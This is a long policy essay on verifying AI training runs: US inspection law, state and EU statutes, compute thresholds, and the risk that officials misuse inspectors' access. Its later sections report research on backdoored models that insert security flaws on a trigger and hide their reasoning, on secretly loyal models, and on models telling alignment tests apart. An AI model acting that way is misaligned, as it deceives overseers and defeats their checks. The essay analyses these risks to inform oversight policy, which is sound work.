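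An agency needs less justification to demand documents than to enter and inspect a site. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency can even investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". But the company must have a chance to challenge the demand in court before it is punished for refusing.

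Some industries get less protection. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn that took cars apart. Police officers arrived without a warrant, asked the owner for his licence and his record of vehicles, and searched the yard when he said he had neither. They found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners should expect inspections. It set three conditions for such a search:

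- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must tell owners to expect inspections and limit their time, place and scope, so that it does the job of a warrant.

The Court has since made clear that few industries qualify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed without first having a chance to challenge the demand. The city argued that hotels were closely regulated, but the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It stressed that those four posed a clear and significant risk to the public, and said that ordinary licences and hygiene rules were not enough to make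 an industry closely regulated.

### Whether AI development is closely regulated

AI development is probably not closely regulated today. The government could make a good case that it is dangerous, especially after models broke into real computer systems in 2026. But *Burger* also depends on a body of rules from which owners can know what to expect, and federal AI rules are mostly voluntary. President Trump's June order bars using its section on models as authority for a mandatory licence. The new state laws require companies to publish and report information, which seems closer to the hotel rules in *Patel* than to the regulation of mines.

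Congress could change this without waiting for decades of regulation to accumulate. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld mine inspections without warrants, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that only old industries could be closely regulated, saying that such a rule would be absurd for a new and dangerous industry like nuclear power. A law that let any official demand any record at any hour would probably fail in court, but one that licensed large training runs and specified who could read which logs, and when, would have a decent chance.

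The advantage of warrantless inspection over an ordinary warrant might be small. The mining law in *Dewey* didn't let inspectors force their way in. If a mine owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order.

Permanent inspectors would need explicit permission from Congress. Federal law already requires government inspectors in slaughterhouses and lets regulators put observers on fishing boats. In *Loper Bright*, boat owners disputed only whether they had to pay these observers. Courts can strike down rules that go beyond what Congress has written, as a federal appeals court did in 2023 with a rule that made charter fishing boats carry trackers reporting their location around the clock. The government had not shown that the law allowed the rule, and it had not dealt with the Fourth Amendment objections. A rule that made AI companies stream live data from every chip could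 face a similar challenge.

### Trade secrets

AI companies will often object that their logs and code are trade secrets. That objection doesn't entitle them to ignore a valid subpoena, although a judge can limit who sees the records and how they are stored. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents, exempts confidential business information, so a competitor shouldn't be able to get the logs through such a request.

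If the government breaks a promise of confidentiality, it may have to pay. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to environmental regulators disclosing pesticide data it had given them. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The government would owe compensation if it disclosed data it had explicitly promised to protect, but not if the law had warned the company that disclosure was possible. An AI company would therefore want the promise written into the law or the inspection agreement. Money would be a poor remedy, though, because a training method leaked to a competitor can't be made secret again.

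Employees also have some protection. Under a 2016 federal law, a person can't be sued or prosecuted for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could use this law to report that her company had lied to an inspector. It is much less clear that she could use it to report a secret training run, because keeping a run secret is not currently illegal.

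### A refused request for scheduler logs

Suppose a Commerce official arrives unannounced and without a warrant at the company with 200,000 chips and asks for last month's scheduler logs. The company's lawyer asks which law the official is relying on, then refuses to hand over the logs.

If the company refuses entry, an official relying on the voluntary testing agreements has to leave. Even under section 705, she can't enter without the company's permission. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his warehouse without a warrant. The company could probably refuse on the same grounds without committing an offence.

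Before she leaves, the official should hand over a written demand to preserve the logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for disobeying section 705. The company can fight over access for months at little risk, but everyone involved in deleting the evidence would be committing a serious crime. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court suggested that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until a judge held a hearing. A physical guard wouldn't protect a database, so the official might ask the company to give a court a hash of the log that day.

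She could then issue a subpoena. Suppose it gives the company two weeks to respond, the government takes another week to go to court, and the judge takes six more to decide. The company would argue that checking its training has nothing to do with the Defense Production Act, and that Commerce never wrote the necessary regulations. It would have a reasonable chance of winning on the second point. Even if it lost, nine weeks would have passed, and an appeal could add months. If the company had started a secret ten-week run a week before her visit, the run would be finishing as the judge ruled. She could still use the log to find out what had happened, but only after the model had been trained.

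A warrant would be much faster. A judge could grant one within a day or two without hearing from the company, if Commerce had already issued a regulation and drawn up a neutral inspection plan. Commerce could do that work now, before any company refuses to cooperate. An FBI agent could also seek a criminal search warrant, but only with probable cause to believe that the logs contained evidence of a crime.

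The official might learn something sooner from other companies. If the AI company rents its chips, she could subpoena the cloud provider's bills and the power company's meter readings. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), a customer generally has no Fourth Amendment claim over business records that someone else holds. The bills would show how many chip-hours the AI company bought, but not what it did with them.

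### State, federal and European statutes

State laws now require more information from AI companies than federal law does. California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert California officials to a model the public doesn't know about. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 doesn't create inspectors to check them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

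New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law. The regulator has long examined banks on their premises, and that experience could be useful if New York ever gave the office a similar power over AI companies.

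Illinois comes closest to verification. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could find that a company had trained a model without following its own safety framework. But the auditor would have to search for any training run the company hadn't mentioned, and a yearly visit is a poor way to do that. The auditor would also be private, with no power to compel anyone to answer questions.

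The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further, but it has not become law. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and provide their code, training data, weights and details of training on request. They could not release a model without complying. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, about half the daily cost of running 40,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour. Officials with the code and training records could check a declared training run in great depth. The bill would be much less useful for finding undeclared runs, because it relies on requests for material rather than entry to data centres.

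The European Union's AI Act already gives officials some of these powers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so refusing could cost a large American company far more than the $10,000 fine in section 705.

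The EU AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A model that an American company trained and used only internally would probably fall outside it. The Act's chapter on these models gives the AI Office no right to enter a company's premises. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, does let Commission inspectors enter the offices of the largest online platforms and ask staff to explain how their algorithms work.

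## What inspection cannot establish

Even if Congress gave inspectors permanent access to the leading AI companies and all their logs, inspectors could firmly confirm only some statements about training. Others would remain doubtful however good the access was, including several that officials care about most.

### Whether there is another run somewhere else

To confirm that a company has no undeclared training run, an inspector has to rule out every place where one could be happening, including rented chips, sites abroad and data centres she doesn't know about. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

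Chip-sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research group, has mapped where AI chips end up, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving roughly 18% for everywhere else. Most of the chips an American company could use are therefore in a country where Congress could authorise a search.

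These records go out of date quickly. Bogaart and colleagues also report that additions to capacity are doubling every nine months. If growth has been steady, total capacity doubles at about the same rate, and an inventory from March 2026 would miss about half the capacity in use in December.

The records also omit chips that are traded illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That amount would buy 75,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. An American company has little reason to smuggle chips it can buy openly, so the records are more likely to omit its contract with an obscure cloud provider.

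Satellite images help most with the largest sites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and the construction, cooling equipment and power lines they need are hard to hide. Five thousand draw 3.5 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary-looking building. Small sites still matter, because a company could spread one training run across several of them. Images can't show whose jobs are running at a site of any size, which is partly why Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

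Together, chip records and satellite images could show that an American company is quite unlikely to own an undeclared site with 100,000 chips, but they would do little to rule out that it rents 5,000 overseas. Harack and colleagues think states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### What the model learned, and why the company trained it

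An inspector might learn from a training job's records that it used 2 million chip-hours and a particular set of data, and still not know what the model learned. The engineers may not know either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a program to predict data, a simpler and less interpretable process.

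Testing the finished model can establish some of what inspection cannot. However, *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake, or that a task is a trap meant to tempt them. This evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in an alignment test fairly weak evidence of alignment. The skills most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

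The company's purpose for a training run is even harder to establish. Planning documents may show why managers approved a run, but two managers can approve the same run for different reasons, and the company can find a new use for the model a month later. The best solution is to write rules that don't depend on purpose. An inspector can check whether a job changed a model's weights, which data it read and who may use the result. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a rule can be easy to verify and still fail to achieve its aim. Even if an inspector proved that a company had kept every run below a certain size, someone would still have to show that runs below that size were safe.

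Reinforcement learning makes even the size of a training run ambiguous. Suppose a company's agents write software for six weeks on 30,000 chips, and employees accept some of the work and reject the rest. Running the model for those six weeks uses about 30 million chip-hours. The company then spends another 2 million chip-hours training the model on the stored work and the employees' decisions. If the training run includes only the second step, it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If it also includes the agents' work, the total is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between these figures, so an honest company could defend reporting a run either above or below it.

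This ambiguity matters because much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

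Inspectors could resolve part of the ambiguity by taking a daily hash of each model in use. If the hash stays the same for a month, that copy was not trained during that time, whatever the company later does with its output. A rule could also require companies to count stored attempts towards any training run that uses them. Inspectors would then need records showing where each batch of training data came from.

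### How a compute threshold ages

Rules based on compute use the size of a training run as a stand-in for how capable the model will be. Size becomes a less reliable guide as developers find ways to get the same capability with fewer operations.

The best public evidence about recent pretraining is OpenAI's own record, which Pachocki published in November 2026. It uses a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

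L = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data in a run, would have suggested a slowdown.

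The curve doesn't show how much of the jump came from bigger runs, which a compute threshold would catch, rather than better methods, which it could miss. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events explain most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had been sitting idle. If so, the steep rate might be temporary.

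The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. The acceleration doesn't appear in two broader indices of capability. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

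An estimate of efficiency is therefore a better starting point for working out how a threshold ages. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency sped up by the same factor, the compute needed would now halve about every four months. This conversion is rough because METR's estimate covers AI progress as a whole.

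If T is the threshold and h the halving time in months, then after t months a developer can match a model that once needed T operations with:

C = T × 2^(−t/h)

For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives these results. The chip numbers are for H100s running for ten weeks at 40% of their peak.

| Age of the threshold | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10^26 FLOP, 40,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP, 40,000 chips |
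| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 14,000 chips | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 5,000 chips |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 5,000 chips | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 600 chips |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 1,800 chips | 2 × 10^23 FLOP, 80 chips |

The last figure is probably too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods save a lot of compute in large runs but little in small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. A developer with 80 chips would therefore miss some of the savings that a large company gets.

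Small training runs can already produce strong models. In September 2026 the AI developer Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, using about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at about $500,000 and the compute at around half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about one six-hundredth of California's threshold. Magic then made the run ten times larger, for about $4 million, and beat every open base model on tests of perplexity while staying well below the European threshold.

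FLOP counts also understate what a site can do in reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds an even faster change in the cost of a given level of AI performance, which has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

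Regulators could lower the threshold every few months, but each cut would cover more ordinary research. Pachocki suggests measuring something closer to capability. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. An inspector could check such a limit fairly easily by testing each new checkpoint on text the company had not seen.

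One weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so an official who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made hardly any progress in that time.

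In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions had the same loss, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall. Ivanov is not certain the result applies to the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

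Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on perplexity would still be worth having. But they say competent auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data, and even they might not be able to tell whether a company had distorted its score or just changed its methods. They also worry about methods that a company discovers but doesn't yet use. Such methods take up no chip-hours, so an inspector could find nothing wrong with any run while the company prepared for a sudden jump.

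### Companies that inspectors don't visit

A programme for the six leading companies would miss developers that have released nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. Such a company might also have no revenue, which would exempt it from the heaviest duties in California's law. The programme would miss smaller developers too. Magic's $4 million run would need fewer than 700 H100s for ten weeks, so an inspection plan that started at 50,000 chips would exclude it.

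The programme could expand, but covering 60 companies at five inspectors each would take 300 people, far more than even the enlarged CAISI that the Institute for Progress has proposed. It would probably make more sense to base the duty on computing power than on a list of named companies. Cloud providers could report any customer who used more than a certain number of chip-hours, and inspectors could visit the few that looked unusual. This would work well for detecting large training runs by unknown companies, but it would miss many small, efficient runs.

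American inspectors can't enter foreign laboratories without an agreement, and some of those laboratories already make models with dangerous skills. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, try to attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Anyone can test such a model once its developer releases it, but no inspector in San Francisco would have learned that GLM 5.3 was in training.

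Inspecting the leading companies is still useful. They probably have the most powerful models, and a government that knew what they were training would know much more than it does now. But an official who reported after six inspections that "no dangerous model is in training" would be claiming far more than the inspections had shown.

### A review can take as long as a run

According to gw, outside estimates of the length of the largest pretraining runs are three to four months. gw also infers that two recent generations of OpenAI's base models were about five or six months apart. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI lasts four months, and a run that began on the same day as a review of that length could finish before the review did. METR's October reviews of Anthropic covered the company's models as of July, so the reviews were already about three months out of date.

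At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress during a 30-day government review as it used to make in 60 days. METR's plausible range is 39 to 90 days. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so the pace could keep rising without the company hiring anyone.

Hiring inspectors takes longest. Someone who applied in December 2026 and needed a high-level clearance might start work between September 2027 and June 2028. Lifland and colleagues think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They may well be wrong about the date, but a programme that took two years to set up would inspect a different kind of company from the one it was designed for.

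The best answer is to have inspectors in place before a run begins. They could agree with the company in advance on the records it will keep, and read the job queue every day. They could then confirm within hours that a new job exists, but re-running part of it or testing the model would still take days or weeks, and a short reinforcement-learning job might finish in the meantime.

AI agents can start far more experiments than people can. If agents raised the number of jobs at a company from 50,000 to 500,000 a month, inspectors who examined 500 a month would check 0.1% of them instead of 1%. Sampling by chip-hours would still cover the large jobs, but inspectors would check a smaller share of the small experiments, which often lead to better methods.

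### Someone still has to decide

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes year by year how governments might slow the race to superintelligence. It relies heavily on verification, including devices that rival powers would install in each other's data centres to enforce pauses in training. One objection is that these devices only produce readings, and an official under great pressure must still decide whether an odd reading is a bookkeeping mistake or a secret project. The plan sets no standard of conduct for that official. The plan's own list of possible disasters supports the objection, because in several of them the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies or leaders talk themselves into accepting a risk.

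Supporters can reply that the plan depends more on incentives than on good character. Each side could destroy the other's newest computers, so neither would gain by cheating. This reply addresses deliberate cheating better than it addresses wishful thinking. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant misjudged the rust that made a hole in the reactor, even though they had no reason to want the damage.

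Ambiguous evidence is easy to dismiss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1% of companies are hiding a training run, and a warning sign, such as an unexplained gap in the logs, appears at 90% of those companies and 20% of honest ones. Among 1,000 companies, the sign would appear at nine that are hiding a run and 198 that are not. An official who assumed the sign was innocent would be right about 96% of the time, and might well stop looking.

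A second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first raises the chance of a hidden run from 4% to 17%, and a third raises it to 48%. An official who explains away each sign as it arrives will miss this increase. But two signs with the same cause, such as one logging failure that affects two reports, should count only once.

The most practical remedy is to settle some decisions beforehand. An inspection rule could require inspectors to visit the site and re-run part of the largest job if more than 5% of chip-hours stay unexplained for two weeks. It could also cover refusals, since it is much easier to establish that a company refused than to prove what it was hiding. Baker and colleagues note that officials could presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

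Officials can't use a fixed rule to make the final decision about a company that cooperates but still can't explain itself. Halting 40,000 chips for a week would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a mistaken halt would make the next one harder to order. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement, which guards against abuse but takes time.

### Ranking the claims

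The ranking below starts with the claims inspectors could confirm most firmly and ends with those they could not confirm at all. It assumes inspectors have permanent access to the company's declared sites, can read its logs and code, and can re-run parts of its jobs.

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one that a particular run produced | High | The hashes either match or they don't |
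| A declared run exists and used about as much compute as the company says | High | The logs, checkpoints and a partial re-run have to agree |
| A particular run stopped on the stated date | High if inspectors were present | The evidence fades within weeks |
| No other large pretraining run took place on the declared chips | Fairly high | Such a run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks |
| The company owns no large undeclared data centre in the United States | Moderate to high | Chip sales, power use and satellite images all offer clues |
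| No undeclared reinforcement learning took place on the declared chips | Moderate | Most of it resembles ordinary use of a model |
| The model lacks a particular dangerous capability | Low to moderate | Testers may fail to bring out a skill that the model has |
| The company trained the model only for the stated purpose | Low | Purposes leave few records and can change |
| The company is training nothing else anywhere | Low | Rented, foreign and small sites are hard to rule out |
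| Every model below the compute threshold is safe | Very low | Better methods keep reducing the compute a capable model needs |
| Nobody in the world is training a more dangerous model | None | Most developers would be outside the inspections |

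## The risk of political misuse and the safeguards proposed

An official who reads inspectors' reports learns which company is ahead, whose last training run failed, and which company can't account for its chips. The government would need that information to judge whether a run is dangerous, but it would be just as useful to an administration that wanted to reward one company or punish another.

### The argument against relying on the executive branch

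*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, by the technology-policy think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the fullest account of the risk of political misuse. The foundation is worried about models with hidden objectives. A developer could give a model a general ideological slant, or a backdoor that makes it act covertly when a particular condition appears. The developer could also train the model to be secretly loyal to a person or organisation and advance their interests whenever it can. A model secretly loyal to an official might overlook intelligence that incriminated him.

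Hidden objectives are hard to find. The foundation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors found a goal that researchers had planted in a model only when they had the weights and the training data. A team that could only ask the model questions failed. Questions alone can easily miss a rare trigger. If it appears in one prompt out of a million, a test with 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including it.

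From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials in all three branches of government rely on models from the same few companies, so a hidden loyalty could affect a great deal of government work.
2. The agencies in a position to test for one all belong to the executive branch.
3. The executive branch has enormous power over the companies. It buys their products, licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and decides which software is secure enough for agencies to use. In 2025 the Pentagon alone signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.
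4. The government's evaluations are classified, so outsiders can't check what the testers looked for.
5. Government testers have every reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president or his officials.

An administration could therefore end up with models that favour it, and the people able to notice would have no reason to say so. The foundation adds that this could happen without anyone giving an order, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it would like.

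The claim about motive is the strongest. The claims about who can test and about secrecy are somewhat overstated, because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models and CAISI published many of its findings until June 2026. The power over chips is also weaker than it sounds, because an American company doesn't need an export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas.

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of inspection. An inspector who only adds up chip-hours has no say in how a model behaves. One who reads training data and tests checkpoints could find a hidden loyalty more easily than almost anyone outside the company, but she would also know exactly what to ask for if her superiors wanted a model to have one.

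Inspectors' reports would probably go to the Super Intelligence Force, whose members already hold many of the government's powers over AI companies.

### Favours, leaks and surveillance

Most of the ways to misuse an inspector's access are simpler than planting a secret loyalty. An official could tell a favoured company when its rival expects to finish a new model, or describe a training method that took the rival two years to develop. He could also order a long re-run of one company's largest job just before a release and leave its competitors alone. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so an official could profit from early knowledge of a failed run. Federal law already bans officials from trading on such information, but enforcing the ban requires detecting the trades.

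Whole-lab inspection would also expose employees, because inspectors could read their messages and perhaps the keystroke records that Choussat and Khoja think most AI companies keep. Those records include messages that someone typed and then deleted. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. An official who disliked the statement could use an inspector's search tool to find out who organised it. Engineers on work visas would have particular reason to worry about what inspectors passed on.

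These are opportunities for misuse. No government inspectors work inside the companies yet, so there are no cases of abuse to examine. The best available evidence is how officials have treated the government's own testers and used the powers they already have.

### White House influence over CAISI

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The AP also reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

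The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

The halt in publishing began in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Officials were increasingly worried that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. Rivalry between agencies may also explain the pause, since some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

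Members of both parties have objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, and pointed out that its public reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements. He also asked about reports that it no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it had been told to study under the administration's own AI plan. Security concerns can hardly explain that omission. But Khanna's letter also cites an assessment of a Chinese model's hacking skills that the centre published with its British counterpart in July, so publication had not stopped entirely.

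Scientists at the centre have also lost some protection. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy on 19 August, removing a rule that nobody should suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. NPR connects the change to a dispute over census research, and nothing suggests that it was aimed at AI. But the policy covers every agency in the department, so a CAISI scientist under pressure to soften a result could no longer cite that rule.

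The evidence shows that the White House controls what the public learns from CAISI, but not that anyone has changed a finding. An inspection team in the same position could do honest work and still be unable to tell the public about it.

### Evidence that officials have misused their leverage

The clearest case began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its models without the restrictions.

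Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions she reviewed. It relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. The government later backed away from this claim, and the judge found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

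A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the security case for a parallel designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The earlier court had found that the administration illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) explains that the label rests on two statutes, each before a different court, which partly accounts for the different rulings.

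Neither case involved inspectors, and it is hard to say whether they would have helped. An inspector could have established within days that Anthropic could not access the military's copies of Claude, which would have removed the main argument against the company. But officials could also have searched the thousands of internal documents in the inspectors' files for a better excuse than the memorandum. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, now sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

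The threat to use the Defense Production Act also matters because section 705 of the Act is the best existing legal basis for inspecting a training run. Hegseth had a different part of the Act in mind, but a company that has seen the Act used as a threat in a contract negotiation will probably resist any demand made under it.

The export-control letter of June 2026 is weaker evidence of misuse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had to switch off two models for everyone within hours. Five Democratic U.S. senators complained in an August 2026 letter that the process was opaque and unpredictable, although they accepted that the security concerns might have been real. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* similarly complains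 that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a company must do to get a release approved. Vague rules make it easy for officials to favour some companies in ways that are hard to prove, but no court or investigator has found an improper motive in this case.

The senators also asked about any changes to a model that officials had demanded, formally or informally, under threat of export controls. Officials could easily use such demands to shape a model's behaviour without leaving a record. The senators' question is not evidence that officials made any, and there is no public evidence that a company has trained a model to favour the administration. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have had enough access to find out.

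Either party can face this temptation. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the Biden White House, which pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation while officials talked publicly about antitrust action. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding that question because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue.

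### The case for government inspectors

Private evaluators lack some of the information and legal powers available to a government inspector. If an inspector notices that someone copied a checkpoint to an unfamiliar server at night, a colleague with the right clearance might know that a foreign intelligence service uses that server. A private auditor could only ask the company about it. A government inspector can also call on officials who can issue subpoenas, seek warrants or stop an export.

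A private evaluator depends on the company's consent. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For a recent report on the risks at four AI companies, METR had to justify every question in advance by linking it to misaligned models. It couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared the questionnaire to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether he knows of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. During one exercise, a single METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and couldn't tell his own manager how it was going.

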